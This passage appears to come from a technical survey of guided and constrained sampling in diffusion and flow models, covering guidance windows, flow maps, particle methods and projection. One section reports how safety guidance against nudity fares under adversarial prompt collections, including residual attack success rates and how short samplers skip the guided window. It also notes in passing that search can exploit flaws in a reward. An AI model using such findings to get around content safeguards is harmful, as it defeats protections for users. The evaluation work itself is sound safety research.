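Making every guidance push equal in size raised the failure rate by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points, from less than 2% to between 17% and 20%. The Fréchet Inception Distance to real images that satisfy the constraint changed by at most 1.2, so a developer who monitored only image quality would not notice the extra failures.

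Weighting by 1/h recovered 35% to 46% of the loss for red pixels and 60% to 69% for brightness. It would recover all of the loss in the two-point comparison above. On images, the steepness of h also varies from sample to sample, and Jaiswal and Farooque attribute the remaining loss to this variation.

Equal pushes lowered the average satisfaction rate in all 26 further configurations tested. The loss ranged from 22.4 points, for brightness at weight one, to 1.1 points, for a filter on molecular properties. It was also small (1.2 to 4.4 points) when the image had to show a cat. The evidence that equal pushes lower satisfaction is therefore good for small images, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the constraint.

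### The price of pushing harder

A larger weight can make up for the lost information. At weight five, fully rescaled guidance satisfied all four pixel constraints on CIFAR-10 in 100% of samples, but the images were much worse. For red pixels, the Fréchet Inception Distance was 187.0 with rescaled guidance and 62.8 with standard guidance from the same classifier. For brightness, it was 81.4 with rescaled guidance and 43.4 with standard guidance. Many of the red-pixel images had collapsed to a red field with a small object in it.

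These figures overstate the disadvantage of rescaling, because at equal weight the rescaled push is much longer. Jaiswal and Farooque also ran the rescaled rule at smaller weights, which allows a comparison at similar satisfaction rates. For red pixels, the rescaled rule reached 95.1% with a distance of 61.7, while their own estimator with the standard rule reached 97.7% with a distance of 50.6. For brightness, the rescaled rule reached 96.8% with a distance of 43.2, while their estimator with the standard rule reached 99.2% with a distance of 39.5. The standard rule is still modestly better on both measures.

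On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rescaled push did better than the standard one when its weight was well chosen. The table gives satisfaction rates for the greyscale constraint.

| Weight | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled push (classifier) | 12.3% | 43.4% | 65.1% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 24.7% |
| Standard push (learned h) | – | – | 33.1% | 44.2% | 51.1% | 60.0% |

Jaiswal and Farooque do not claim that their CIFAR-10 finding holds for this model. The two rules differ here in both total push and timing, and nobody has compared them at equal total push. Results with the standard push were still improving at weight 75, where the sweep ended, so its best result is unknown.

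In the rescaled row, raising the weight from 10 to 75 cut the satisfaction rate by 40 points. This matters for safety because an operator who responds to failures by raising the weight could cause more of them.

### Repulsion from unsafe images

Limiting guidance to part of the schedule began as a way to improve image quality. In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that images improved when guidance was applied only within a range of noise levels. Developers of safety methods adopted similar windows, mostly by trial and error. Safe Denoiser, for example, acts only from step 1,000 down to step 780.

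Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, set out to explain when safety guidance is needed. Their method requires a set of N unsafe images y₁, …, y_N. It measures how far an image x is from this set by the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions, which here compares the single image x with the whole set. Up to a constant, it equals

E(x) = −(2/N) Σ k(x, yᵢ), where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x−y‖²/(2σ²))

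The kernel k is near 1 for similar images and near 0 for very different ones. The gradient of E is

∇E(x) = (2/σ²) · Z(x) · (x − Σ wᵢ yᵢ)

Z(x) is the average of the kernel values, and the weights wᵢ are those values normalized to sum to one. The push therefore points away from a weighted average of the most similar unsafe images and fades when no unsafe image is close.

At each step inside the window, the sampler computes the clean-sample estimate, adds λ∇E to it, and continues denoising from the altered estimate. The user sets the strength λ, while the bandwidth σ adapts to the data so that the kernel is about 0.05 at the typical distance to nearby unsafe images. Like plug-in guidance, the method treats the clean-sample estimate as a finished image.

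Kim and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps. The unsafe set consisted of 515 images that NudeNet, a nudity detector, had given a probability above 0.6. The prompts came from three collections that attackers had optimised to produce nudity. The table gives the percentage of outputs that NudeNet scored above the same threshold. SAFREE is a safeguard that edits the prompt's embedding.

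| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 12.7 | 20.7 | 46.9 |
| SAFREE and Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 |

SAFREE accounts for much of the improvement, and Safety-Guided Flow then removes between 30% and 82% of the remaining failures. The 5.1% rate is 4 images out of 79, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 12%. On the largest collection, more than two in five attacks still succeed. NudeNet was also used to select the unsafe set, so the method may be partly steering away from what this detector recognises.

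### The critical-window theorem

Kim and colleagues support early guidance with a theorem based on control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots away from obstacles. Let b(x) be a safety margin that is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Time s runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, and the state follows

dx/ds = f(s, x) + λ(s) ∇E(x)

where f is the velocity of the base model. The theorem makes two assumptions about states near the boundary, where |b| ≤ δ:

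- Alignment: ∇b · ∇E ≥ μ for some μ > 0, so the push always increases the safety margin at a minimum rate.
- Bounded drift: |∇b · f| ≤ L(s) |b|, so the base model changes the margin only slowly near the boundary.

According to the theorem, a path has a margin of at least δ at time s_c if

exp(∫₀^{s_c} L ds) · b(x₀) + μ ∫₀^{s_c} λ(u) exp(∫_u^{s_c} L ds) du ≥ δ

The exponential in the second term is largest for small u, so if the total strength ∫λ is fixed, moving guidance earlier makes the condition easier to meet. Kim and colleagues add that guidance can stop at s_c if the base model never carries a safe state back across the boundary after that time.

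The alignment assumption is doubtful in the same steps where guidance should be applied according to the theorem. In those steps, the push moves a blurred estimate of the clean sample away from an average of unsafe images. That average probably differs from acceptable images in pose, lighting and background as well as in nudity, so the push may barely increase the margin or even reduce it. Kim and colleagues list the assumed alignment as a limitation and propose to study the mismatch in future work. The theorem requires alignment at every state near the boundary, but even the trained push for the digit 3 matched its reference only roughly.

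They call the drift assumption strong, but defend it by arguing that a path reaches the unsafe region only near the end of generation, when the base model makes small changes. This defence concerns late steps, while the theorem applies the assumption to the early window. They also note that some fast samplers for diffusion language models violate the assumption by making larger changes in later steps.

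The proof also has a gap. The drift assumption allows the base model to pull safe paths back towards the boundary, but the proof treats the drift as carrying them further into safety. Suppose b(x) = x, the push has constant size 1, and the base velocity is −Lx. Both assumptions hold. A displacement of 1 at the start shrinks to exp(−L s_c) by time s_c, whereas the formula gives exp(+L s_c). Later guidance is more effective in this case. The conclusion that earlier guidance is better also requires the base model to move safe paths away from the boundary.

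### How long a push lasts

Whether the base model pulls paths back depends on the noise level and the sampler. Both effects are easy to compute for the two-point data near x = 0, midway between the two outcomes. The table shows how much a small displacement contributes to the final outcome, relative to the same displacement at ᾱ = 0.41. At that level, the midpoint becomes unstable for a sampler that adds noise.

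| ᾱ at the time of the push | Sampler that adds noise | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

When the sampler adds noise, guidance works best at the moment the sample commits to an outcome. A deterministic sampler preserves the effect of early guidance almost unchanged, so guiding early has no disadvantage there as long as the direction is right. Late guidance has little effect with either sampler unless it is as strong as the exact guidance, which grows late in sampling.

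### Three experiments on the window

Kim and colleagues varied the window in three experiments, all with SAFREE on. Time runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. In one experiment, every window started at 1.0 and ended at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0.05, with the same strength at each step. Longer windows therefore applied more guidance in total, so another experiment lowered the strength as the window grew to keep the total constant. The third moved a window of roughly fixed length from 1.0–0.8 to 0.2–0.05.

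In all three, a window of 1.0–0.8 or 1.0–0.6 gave the fewest unsafe images, and the failure rate rose as the window became longer or moved later. Safe Denoiser showed the same pattern with one exception.

In the experiment with equal strength per step, the longer windows include all the guidance of the shorter ones, so the additional later guidance must have made some images unsafe again. Kim and colleagues suggest that prolonged repulsion destabilises denoising and leaves samples in unsafe regions. The guidance strength of 0.03 may have contributed. It was twenty times the 0.0015 used for the failure rates in the table above, and even the experiment with constant total guidance never went below about 0.006. A longer window might do less harm at 0.0015.

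Another of their tests favours longer windows. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it reproduced training images, then used those images as the set to avoid. They measured copying by the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images.

| Window | Similarity | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.437 | 41.2 |
| 1.0–0.8 | 0.338 | 32.4 |
| 1.0–0.6 | 0.328 | 35.7 |
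| 1.0–0.4 | 0.334 | 37.0 |
| 1.0–0.2 | 0.324 | 40.4 |
| 1.0–0.05 | 0.317 | 43.1 |

Guiding only during the first fifth of the schedule achieves over 80% of the reduction in copying. Extending the window achieves the rest but lowers quality considerably. Later guidance plausibly reduces copying further because the constraint depends partly on detail, which becomes visible only at lower noise.

Early guidance is also useful outside safety. *Follow the Mean* (Curvo, Zhdanov and colleagues, 2026) steers a text-to-image flow model towards a small set of example images. The push points from the model's clean-sample estimate to a weighted average of the examples, which has the same form as exact guidance with the examples as the acceptable set. The method multiplies this push by the square of the remaining time, so its weight falls to a quarter by the halfway point, and switches it off for the last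 15% of the flow (ᾱ above about 0.97).

Curvo and colleagues stop guidance before the end because the weighted average then collapses onto the single nearest example while the unadjusted push grows without limit, so continued guidance would pull the sample towards a copy of that example. Early on, the average covers many examples and reflects what they have in common.

### Why "early" and "middle" can mean the same noise level

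Converting step numbers to noise levels removes much of the apparent conflict between these results and the experiments of Moreira and colleagues. Their sliding window worked best near step 400 on CIFAR-10 and step 700 on CelebA-HQ.

The CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ models use a linear schedule, in which β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, so generation starts at ᾱ ≈ 0.00004. Stable Diffusion 1 uses a gentler schedule, in which √β rises evenly and β goes from 0.00085 to 0.012, so generation starts at ᾱ ≈ 0.005. The linear schedule reaches that noise level only at about step 730.

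| Model | Steps where guidance worked best, or the chosen window | ᾱ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Spectral Guidance | near 400 | 0.19 |
| CelebA-HQ, Spectral Guidance | near 700 | 0.007 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Safe Denoiser | 1,000–780 | 0.005–0.044 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Safety-Guided Flow (1.0–0.8) | 1,000–800 | 0.005–0.037 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Safety-Guided Flow (1.0–0.6) | 1,000–600 | 0.005–0.16 |

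Safe Denoiser's window at the very start of generation covers the same noise levels as steps 730 to 550, in the middle of the linear schedule, including the level that worked best for CelebA-HQ. Stable Diffusion never reaches the noise levels in the first quarter of a linear schedule, so its early windows are not evidence that guidance works at extreme noise.

The conversion does not explain why CIFAR-10 peaks at a much larger ᾱ. This is probably because of image size, since the coarse content of larger images forms at higher noise. Stable Diffusion generates 512 by 512 pixel images, which suggests that their coarse content also forms early. Nudity in particular might depend on the pose and layout, which form first.

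This last step is conjecture. Stable Diffusion adds noise to a compressed representation rather than to pixels, and the prompt restricts the possible images from the start. Kim and colleagues did not measure the noise level at which nudity becomes predictable. The nearest evidence is the greyscale classifier for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It beat a constant guess by less than one percentage point at ᾱ ≈ 0.014, about 2.2 points at 0.08 and 3.6 points at 0.28. Most of the greyscale signal therefore appears after the 1.0–0.8 window ends, and a window chosen for nudity could miss almost all of it.

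A direct test would measure the variance of h for the unsafe content at each noise level, then compare guidance windows at several guidance strengths. Until someone does this, a window's success with one constraint and model is weak evidence that it will work for another.

### Samplers with very few steps

If a guidance window is defined as a share of the schedule, the number of steps it covers also depends on the sampler. The range from 1.0 to 0.8 contains about ten steps of a 50-step sampler but is shorter than one step of a 4-step sampler. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, report that Safety-Guided Flow modifies none of the steps in the 4-step case. With even spacing, the four steps end at 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, all outside the window. Code that checks where a step starts would guide the first one. However, that step starts from pure noise, where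 an ideal clean-sample estimate is the same for every noise sample.

Choi and Yoon therefore applied Safety-Guided Flow throughout generation in their 4-step tests. On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, it reduced the failure rate only from 70.9% to 65.8%. With an 8-step version of the text-to-image model FLUX, the failure rate rose from 64.6% to 72.2%.

Besides the window, the fresh noise that the original implementation adds after each correction contributes to the failures, because a short schedule leaves few steps to remove it. When Choi and Yoon left out this noise, the 8-step failure rate fell to 60.8%, slightly lower than without guidance.

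Their own method changes the velocity of the flow instead. Let g be a detector's probability that the clean-sample estimate is unsafe. The change in velocity is

t/(1−t) × ∇g/(1−g)

with t = 1 at pure noise. Dividing by 1−g, the estimated probability of a safe result, preserves the factor 1/h that rescaling discards. The factor t/(1−t) is infinite at the first step, so Choi and Yoon cap it.

The exact change in velocity stays finite. It equals the difference between the average of all candidates and the average of the safe ones, divided by t. The infinity arises because Choi and Yoon differentiate g with respect to the clean-sample estimate rather than the noisy state. This omits the matrix J, which shrinks in proportion to 1−t near pure noise and would cancel the growing factor.

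The choice of cap greatly affects the failure rate. The table compares failure rates on the same nudity prompts when the first step is unguided and when the cap applies from t = 0.95 or t = 0.99.

| Sampler | No guidance | First step unguided | Cap at 0.95 | Cap at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, 8 steps | 64.6% | 58.2% | 36.7% | 26.6% |
| 4-step model distilled from FLUX | 70.9% | 26.6% | 15.2% | 6.3% |

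Choi and Yoon take this as evidence that early guidance is important. But with four evenly spaced steps, the first step carries about 80% of the total weight under the lower cap and 92% under the higher one. Leaving it out removes most of the guidance, so the comparison confounds timing with strength. The higher cap also degrades harmless images when the method runs on every prompt. At the largest strength tested on FLUX, the Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 62.3 without guidance to 67.5 with the higher cap and 63.6 with the lower one.

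## Better estimates from previews, flow maps and particles

Look-ahead avoids the error of plug-in guidance by generating finished samples, or previews, from the current noisy state and scoring each one. This takes a lot of compute. Since late 2025, researchers have reduced the amount needed by training networks that produce a finished sample in one step and by shifting compute to the most promising samples.

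### Counting successes

The Monte Carlo estimate of h is the share of K previews, each run with fresh noise, that land in C. Its typical relative error is √((1−h)/(Kh)). For h = 0.01, reducing this error to 10% takes 9,900 previews. With only 20 previews, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none lands in C, in which case the estimate is zero and gives no gradient.

Suppose a 50-step sampler draws 20 previews before every step. The previews alone take 20 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 25,500 network evaluations. The same computation would produce 510 complete unguided samples, about five of which would meet a constraint that 1% of samples satisfy.

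Successful previews can also be used to estimate the push, which points from the clean-sample estimate to the average acceptable candidate. The average of the successful previews approximates that candidate. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator for general rewards, weighting each preview in proportion to exp(r).

In the two-point example every success is exactly +1, so a single success gives the exact push. But successes become rare where the push matters most. At ᾱ = 0.5 and x = −1, h is 0.056, and a batch of 20 previews has a 68% chance of containing a success. At ᾱ = 0.9 the required push is 19, and the first success would take more than 150 million previews on average.

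Potaptchik and colleagues also describe an estimator that uses information from failed previews. It keeps each preview's random noise fixed, shifts the noisy state slightly, and measures how the preview's reward changes. This requires a smooth reward. Under a hard constraint, a tiny shift almost never turns a failure into a success, so the derivative is zero and developers again have to choose a smooth substitute.

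In a two-dimensional test with 128 previews per step, the estimator that only weights previews was more accurate than the other estimator. Its sliced Wasserstein distance to the correct distribution was 0.29, compared with 0.51 for the other. It was much worse than the other on handwritten digits, and Potaptchik and colleagues left it out of their main results on ImageNet photographs because it consistently scored lower than a simple search. A hard constraint therefore cannot directly use the estimator that works best on images.

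### Flow maps

A flow map is a network that takes a state on a flow model's deterministic path and returns the state at any later point on that path, including the end, without computing the steps between. It predicts the average velocity between the two points. Over a very short interval, this average must equal the base model's velocity. Over longer intervals, training enforces consistency, for example by requiring two successive jumps to reach the same state as one long jump.

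The clean-sample estimate is a crude flow map. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that on the straight noising paths of flow matching, the estimate equals a single step to the end at the current velocity. But the generation path curves, so at high noise this straight step produces a blurry image, while a good flow map produces a sharp one. The paper also shows that replacing the flow map with the straight step turns flow-map guidance into DPS.

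Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, introduced a method called Flow Map Trajectory Tilting. It scores the flow map's endpoint, differentiates the score with respect to the noisy state, and multiplies the gradient by the share of the path already completed, so the push starts at zero. The resulting samples do not follow the intended reward-weighted distribution, so each one also carries a weight that corrects for the difference. The logarithm of this weight is

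∫ r(endpoint predicted at time s) ds

This is the reward of the previews, accumulated over time. The other terms cancel because the predicted endpoint stays the same along an unguided deterministic path. With a perfect model and small steps, the weighted samples converge to the intended distribution as their number grows.

The weights show how much correction each type of look-ahead needs. Sabour and colleagues steered 10,000 two-dimensional samples from a ring towards a zigzag shape. With the clean-sample estimate, the weights became so uneven that the sampler redrew its population more than 150 times in 500 steps, and the samples collapsed into blobs. With the flow map, the sampler redrew its population 6 times and reproduced the zigzag.

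The image tests used a flow map distilled from the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev in about four hours on eight A100 GPUs. They used a search version of the method that keeps the best-scoring samples, so they measure how well it finds good images, not whether it samples correctly. During generation, a vision-language model judged whether the prompt was a correct caption for the preview. A different model scored the finished images on UniGenBench++, a benchmark of 600 prompts. Best-of-N generates complete images independently and keeps those with the highest reward.

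| Method | Criteria satisfied | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no search | 61.8% | 180 |
| Best-of-N | 73.8% | 11,520 |
| Guided search, clean-sample estimate | 72.9% | 11,520 |
| Guided search, one-step flow map | 74.9% | 3,840 |
| Guided search, two-step flow map | 75.6% | 6,720 |

Guidance on the clean-sample estimate scored slightly lower than picking the best of many unguided images (best-of-N). The flow map beat both with less compute, but by only one to three points. Best-of-N with another distilled version of FLUX, which produces good but less varied images, scored highest.

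The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to check the objects, counts, colours and positions in each image. The flow map scored 0.79 and the clean-sample estimate scored 0.75. The clean-sample estimate used a quarter as much computation as the flow map, but a look-ahead of four ordinary sampling steps used the same amount as the flow map and also scored 0.75.

One of Sabour and colleagues' rewards resembles a hard constraint because it requires part of the image to stay black. With the clean-sample estimate, the search darkened the forbidden region but did not consistently move the content out of it. With the flow map, the example images satisfied the requirement, but the paper gives no satisfaction rate for this test. Sabour and colleagues also warn that the search can exploit flaws in the reward. To prevent this, they had to write detailed questions for the vision-language model.

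Huang and colleagues follow a single path, alternating flow-map jumps with gradient steps on the endpoint's reward. In their GenEval tests, this method scored 0.77 with 20 network evaluations, matching Sabour and colleagues' method with 1,400. With 100 evaluations, it scored 0.80. When enlarging dog photographs fourfold, it achieved a Fréchet Inception Distance of 29.5, compared with 60.0 for DPS. But FlowDPS, which like DPS relies on the one-step estimate, reached 34.6, so most of that improvement does not require a flow map.

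### Why one endpoint is not enough

A flow map predicts where one deterministic run will end, whereas h depends on all the clean samples that could have produced the noisy state. In the two-point example with equal shares, every deterministic path left of zero ends at −1. An exact flow map therefore returns −1 for x = −1 at ᾱ = 0.01, even though the clean sample has a 45% chance of being +1.

Its output also stays at −1 when x moves slightly, so guidance from the endpoint does not push x, whereas plug-in guidance at least pushes it in the right direction there. A trained flow map is a smooth network and would have some slope near zero, but only because it is imprecise. The weights of Sabour and colleagues could still correct a large population of paths by favouring those that happen to be on the right, but they cannot correct a single guided path.

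Following one endpoint also reduces variety. Huang and colleagues calculate the effect for Gaussian data with a quadratic reward. With a data variance of 1 and a guidance strength of 1, the reward-weighted distribution has variance 0.33, while guidance on the flow map's endpoint leaves a variance of 0.002. Stopping guidance early restores much of the lost variety. Huang and colleagues present their method as a way to find high-reward samples close to the base model's path, and do not aim for the reward-weighted distribution.

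Potaptchik and colleagues' Meta Flow Maps return a different endpoint for each draw of fresh noise. Training starts by adding independent noise to two copies of a clean image. The network receives the first noisy copy as an extra input and uses the second as an intermediate point for learning the flow from pure noise to the clean image. The clean image is a random draw from the images that could have produced the first copy, so the network learns to generate such draws. Flow-map training then lets it generate each draw in a single evaluation.

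Differences among previews from the same state show how much of the final sample is still undetermined at that noise level. On ImageNet, four such previews differ noticeably at ᾱ ≈ 0.06, though their content is similar, and are nearly identical at ᾱ ≈ 0.31.

In a two-dimensional measurement problem with a known answer, Meta Flow Maps were more accurate than DPS with as few as two to four previews per step. They were also more accurate than a particle method that used 4,096 samples and guided its search with the clean-sample estimate. DPS put too many samples in the largest cluster. The same error appeared when the task was to generate handwritten digits in set proportions, while the Meta Flow Map came closer to the correct proportions as the number of previews grew.

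On ImageNet, guidance with one preview per step achieved a higher average reward than the best of 1,000 unguided images, using less than a hundredth of the network evaluations. With one preview, the exponential and the logarithm in the estimator cancel, leaving the gradient of that preview's reward. On average, following this gradient raises the expected reward, but it differs from the exact push, so the experiment shows efficient optimisation rather than correct sampling.

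Potaptchik and colleagues prove that with a perfect map, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/(number of steps) + 1/(number of previews). The constant in this bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the bound is too loose to be useful for images.

*Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) developed the same kind of map at about the same time. It distils the map from an existing flow model by combining two noisy copies of an image into one cleaner copy, as Bellchambers did. On a 32-fold enlargement task, guidance with this map gave a better trade-off between quality and computation than DPS.

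The second method needs no new training. It adds noise to the current state and applies an ordinary flow map, so each draw of noise gives a different endpoint. These endpoints do not have the right distribution, so the method weights them to correct it. One factor in the weight of an endpoint z is exp(−‖xₜ − √ᾱ z‖²/(2(1−ᾱ))), which measures how plausible the current state is as a noisy version of z. With the full weights, the estimated push approaches the exact one as the number of endpoints grows.

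Holderrieth and colleagues weighted the endpoints by reward alone in their text-to-image experiments and rescaled the gradient terms to equal length, because the correction terms far outweigh the reward at high resolution. The guarantee does not cover this simplified version, which still scored 0.785 on GenEval with 64 previews per guided step, compared with 0.748 for the best of 64 images and 0.737 for guidance on a single flow-map endpoint.

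That run takes about 1,300 network evaluations, while Huang and colleagues report a score of 0.80 with 100 evaluations and a single endpoint. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is loose. GenEval also scores each image separately, so it cannot measure whether a method produces each acceptable image with the right frequency, which is the main theoretical advantage of random endpoints.

Holderrieth and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become very noisy when the base model rarely produces high-reward samples, which is the same problem as in the example of the 20 failed previews. A one-step map makes each preview take less compute, but the number of previews needed still grows as 1/h. Errors in the distilled map also carry over into the estimate.

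### Particle methods

Particle methods, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, run many samples in parallel and shift computation to the promising ones. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a version with guidance, which works as follows:

1. Start N samples, called particles, from pure noise and give each a weight of 1.
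2. Move every particle one denoising step, with an approximate push.
3. Multiply each weight by the particle's estimated success after the step divided by the estimate before it. Then multiply by the probability density of that step without the push, divided by its density with the push.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, resample. This means drawing N particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so that some are copied and others disappear, and then making the weights equal.
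5. At the end, replace the estimate of success with the constraint itself, so that particles outside C get a weight of zero.

The weights compensate for errors in the push. If the push and the estimate of success were both exact, the two factors in step 3 would cancel and the weights would stay constant.

The average final weight estimates the probability that the base model's output lies in C. Subedi and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any number of particles and any choice of guidance, provided the push cannot rule out steps that the base model could take. The estimate is therefore correct on average over many runs, but a single run can be far off. Plain sampling is also unbiased, but if that probability is 0.00001, 99% of runs with 1,000 samples give an estimate of zero and most of the rest give 0.001.

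The particles follow the correct distribution only as N approaches infinity. With finite N, the check in step 5 still ensures that every particle with positive weight lies in C, but a run can end with no such particle. Many of the survivors can also descend from one ancestor, which distorts how often each acceptable sample appears. Subedi and colleagues separate the copies by making small random moves after resampling.

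The DireSMC method was tested on a diffusion model that imitates a climate simulator. The event was a July both extremely hot and extremely dry over the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. The test used 1,024 particles and 200 steps, and the reference probabilities came from about 10 million unguided samples.

| Reference probability | Mean estimate ÷ reference | Spread between runs | Speed-up over plain sampling |
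|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00314 | 0.97 | 7% | 9× |
| 0.000212 | 0.99 | 11% | 47× |
| 0.0000139 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413× |

Plain sampling would need about 11 million samples to match the 8% spread in the last row. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the rarity of the event, while the accuracy of DireSMC stayed roughly level.

The method succeeds even though its guidance, like reconstruction guidance, relies on a Gaussian centred on the clean-sample estimate. Subedi and colleagues describe this approximation as poor at high noise, so they phase the guidance in gradually. In a test on a mixture of Gaussians, they left it off for the noisiest tenth of the schedule. The climate event is also a favourable case because it depends on regional averages, which remain visible at higher noise than fine detail.

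### Early scores that discard good candidates

For a constraint on finer detail, an early score may be little better than a guess, and a sampler that resamples on it can discard candidates that would have succeeded. In *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how well early scores predict the final ranking of candidates from FLUX.1-dev. They generated 20 images for each of 100 prompts, using 35 steps per image, and scored the clean-sample estimates at intermediate steps. They then compared the rankings from those scores with the final ranking.

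At step 7, an ordinary reward model ordered 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Such models learn from finished images, and Yu and colleagues found that they give higher scores to cartoon-like candidates, whose bold edges already look complete in a blurred estimate. Photorealistic candidates score badly at this stage because their detail has not yet formed.

To correct this bias, they trained the reward model on intermediate estimates, with the score of the finished image as the target. This resembles how Guo and colleagues learn h from the outcomes of model runs. Training starts with nearly clean estimates and gradually moves to noisier ones. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly and the chance that the best candidate survives a cut, averaged over cuts that keep between 10% and 90% of candidates.

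| Step (of 35) | Pairs in the right order, before training | After | Best candidate survives, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 63% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| 14 | 76% | 82% | 86% | 92% |
| 21 | 85% | 87% | 94% | 96% |

Training helps most at the earliest step, but a cut there still loses the best candidate about one time in five.

Yu and colleagues also compared search methods, giving each the compute needed to generate six complete images per prompt and using an ordinary reward model both to guide the search and to score the results. Best-of-N scored 0.321. Feynman–Kac steering, a particle method that resamples on one-step predictions, scored 0.313, and an improved particle method scored 0.315. Poor early scores only partly explain why the particle methods did worse. They also need random steps to separate their copies, and FLUX produces worse images with a random sampler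 even when it takes three times as many steps. Deterministic versions of the same two methods, which only discard candidates, scored 0.316 and 0.323. Yu and colleagues' own method, which combines simple pruning, the retrained reward model and a technique for making candidates more varied, scored 0.331.

Previews can also improve early scores. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAILMIX, which adds previews to Feynman–Kac steering. At a few checkpoints, TRAILMIX copies each particle, finishes the copy in a handful of coarse steps and scores the resulting preview image. It then applies the weakest selection pressure that brings the previews' weighted average score up to a target. If the average already meets the target, it adds no new pressure.

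The table gives scores out of 100 for prompts with rare combinations of objects, such as two unusual animals together. GPT-4o scored the images, which the methods had selected using a different reward model.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion XL | Network evaluations | Reward-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 37.0 | 55.4 | 200 | 1 |
| Best of 4 | 46.4 | 62.7 | 800 | 4 |
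| Best of 8 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 1,600 | 8 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles | 46.2 | 60.0 | 800 | 24 |
| TRAILMIX, 4 particles | 57.6 | 69.0 | 928 | 12 |

Resampling on one-step predictions was no better than choosing the best of four finished images, which takes the same number of network evaluations. TRAILMIX scored 9 to 11 points higher than Feynman–Kac steering, with 16% more network evaluations and half as many calls to the reward model. It changes both the previews and the selection pressure, so this comparison does not show how much each contributes.

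The advantage was smaller on ordinary prompts. On GenEval, TRAILMIX did about as well as choosing the best of eight images with both models. With 16 particles, it matched what Feynman–Kac steering and Best-of-N achieved with 64, but with only two particles it did worse than both.

### Outcomes that are still open

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the finished sample, so a perfect flow map could compute that sample from the noise in one network evaluation. We could then check each start without a full run, and if 1% of samples meet a constraint, finding one that meets it would take about 100 evaluations on average.

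When the sampler adds noise, the outcome also depends on random numbers it has not drawn yet. Even a perfect preview method can then give only the chance of success, which at high noise is almost the same from every state. In the two-point example at ᾱ = 0.01, the chance is 45% from x = −1 and 55% from x = +1. Telling these two states apart with reasonable confidence takes about 200 previews from each. Starting from the better state instead of picking one at random raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%.

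Adding particles does not remove this limit. Resampling in proportion to the exact h gives the same distribution of noisy states as exact guidance, so perfect selection in the early steps raises the satisfaction rate no more than exact guidance does.

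## Projection, barrier functions and rejection

A method can guarantee a constraint without predicting early in denoising how a sample will turn out, as long as it can enforce or check the constraint at the end. Projection moves a sample to the nearest point in the constraint set C. Barrier functions correct each step just enough to bring the sample into C by the end. Rejection discards finished samples that fall outside C. All three need an exact test for C, and projection and barrier functions also need a formula for C that a solver can use.

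### Projecting after every step

The projection of a state x onto C is the nearest point in C:

P(x) = the y in C that minimises ‖y − x‖²

*Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024) applies projection throughout generation. At each noise level, its sampler, PDM, takes several small steps along the score with fresh noise and projects the result onto C after every step. The last operation is a projection, so the finished sample lies in C whenever the solver succeeds. The paper's guarantee covers convex sets, which contain the line segment between any two of their points. A closed convex set has exactly one nearest point to any given point, and standard solvers can find it.

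Paths that avoid an obstacle do not form a convex set, because the average of a path that passes on the left and one that passes on the right may run through the obstacle. A solver can therefore stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but still violates the constraint. PDM nevertheless found a collision-free path in every run on two obstacle maps, while a conditional diffusion planner succeeded in 77.1% and 53.3% of runs. Applying the solver only once, to the planner's finished paths, left both rates unchanged.

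A single late projection can also damage the sample. When Christopher and colleagues generated microscope images of a material with a required porosity, PDM met the requirement exactly and matched the image quality of a conditional model. A single projection at the end also met the requirement, but visibly degraded the images. Repeated projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Users can reduce this computation by beginning the projections later or by starting the solver from its previous solution.

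### Why projection distorts noisy states

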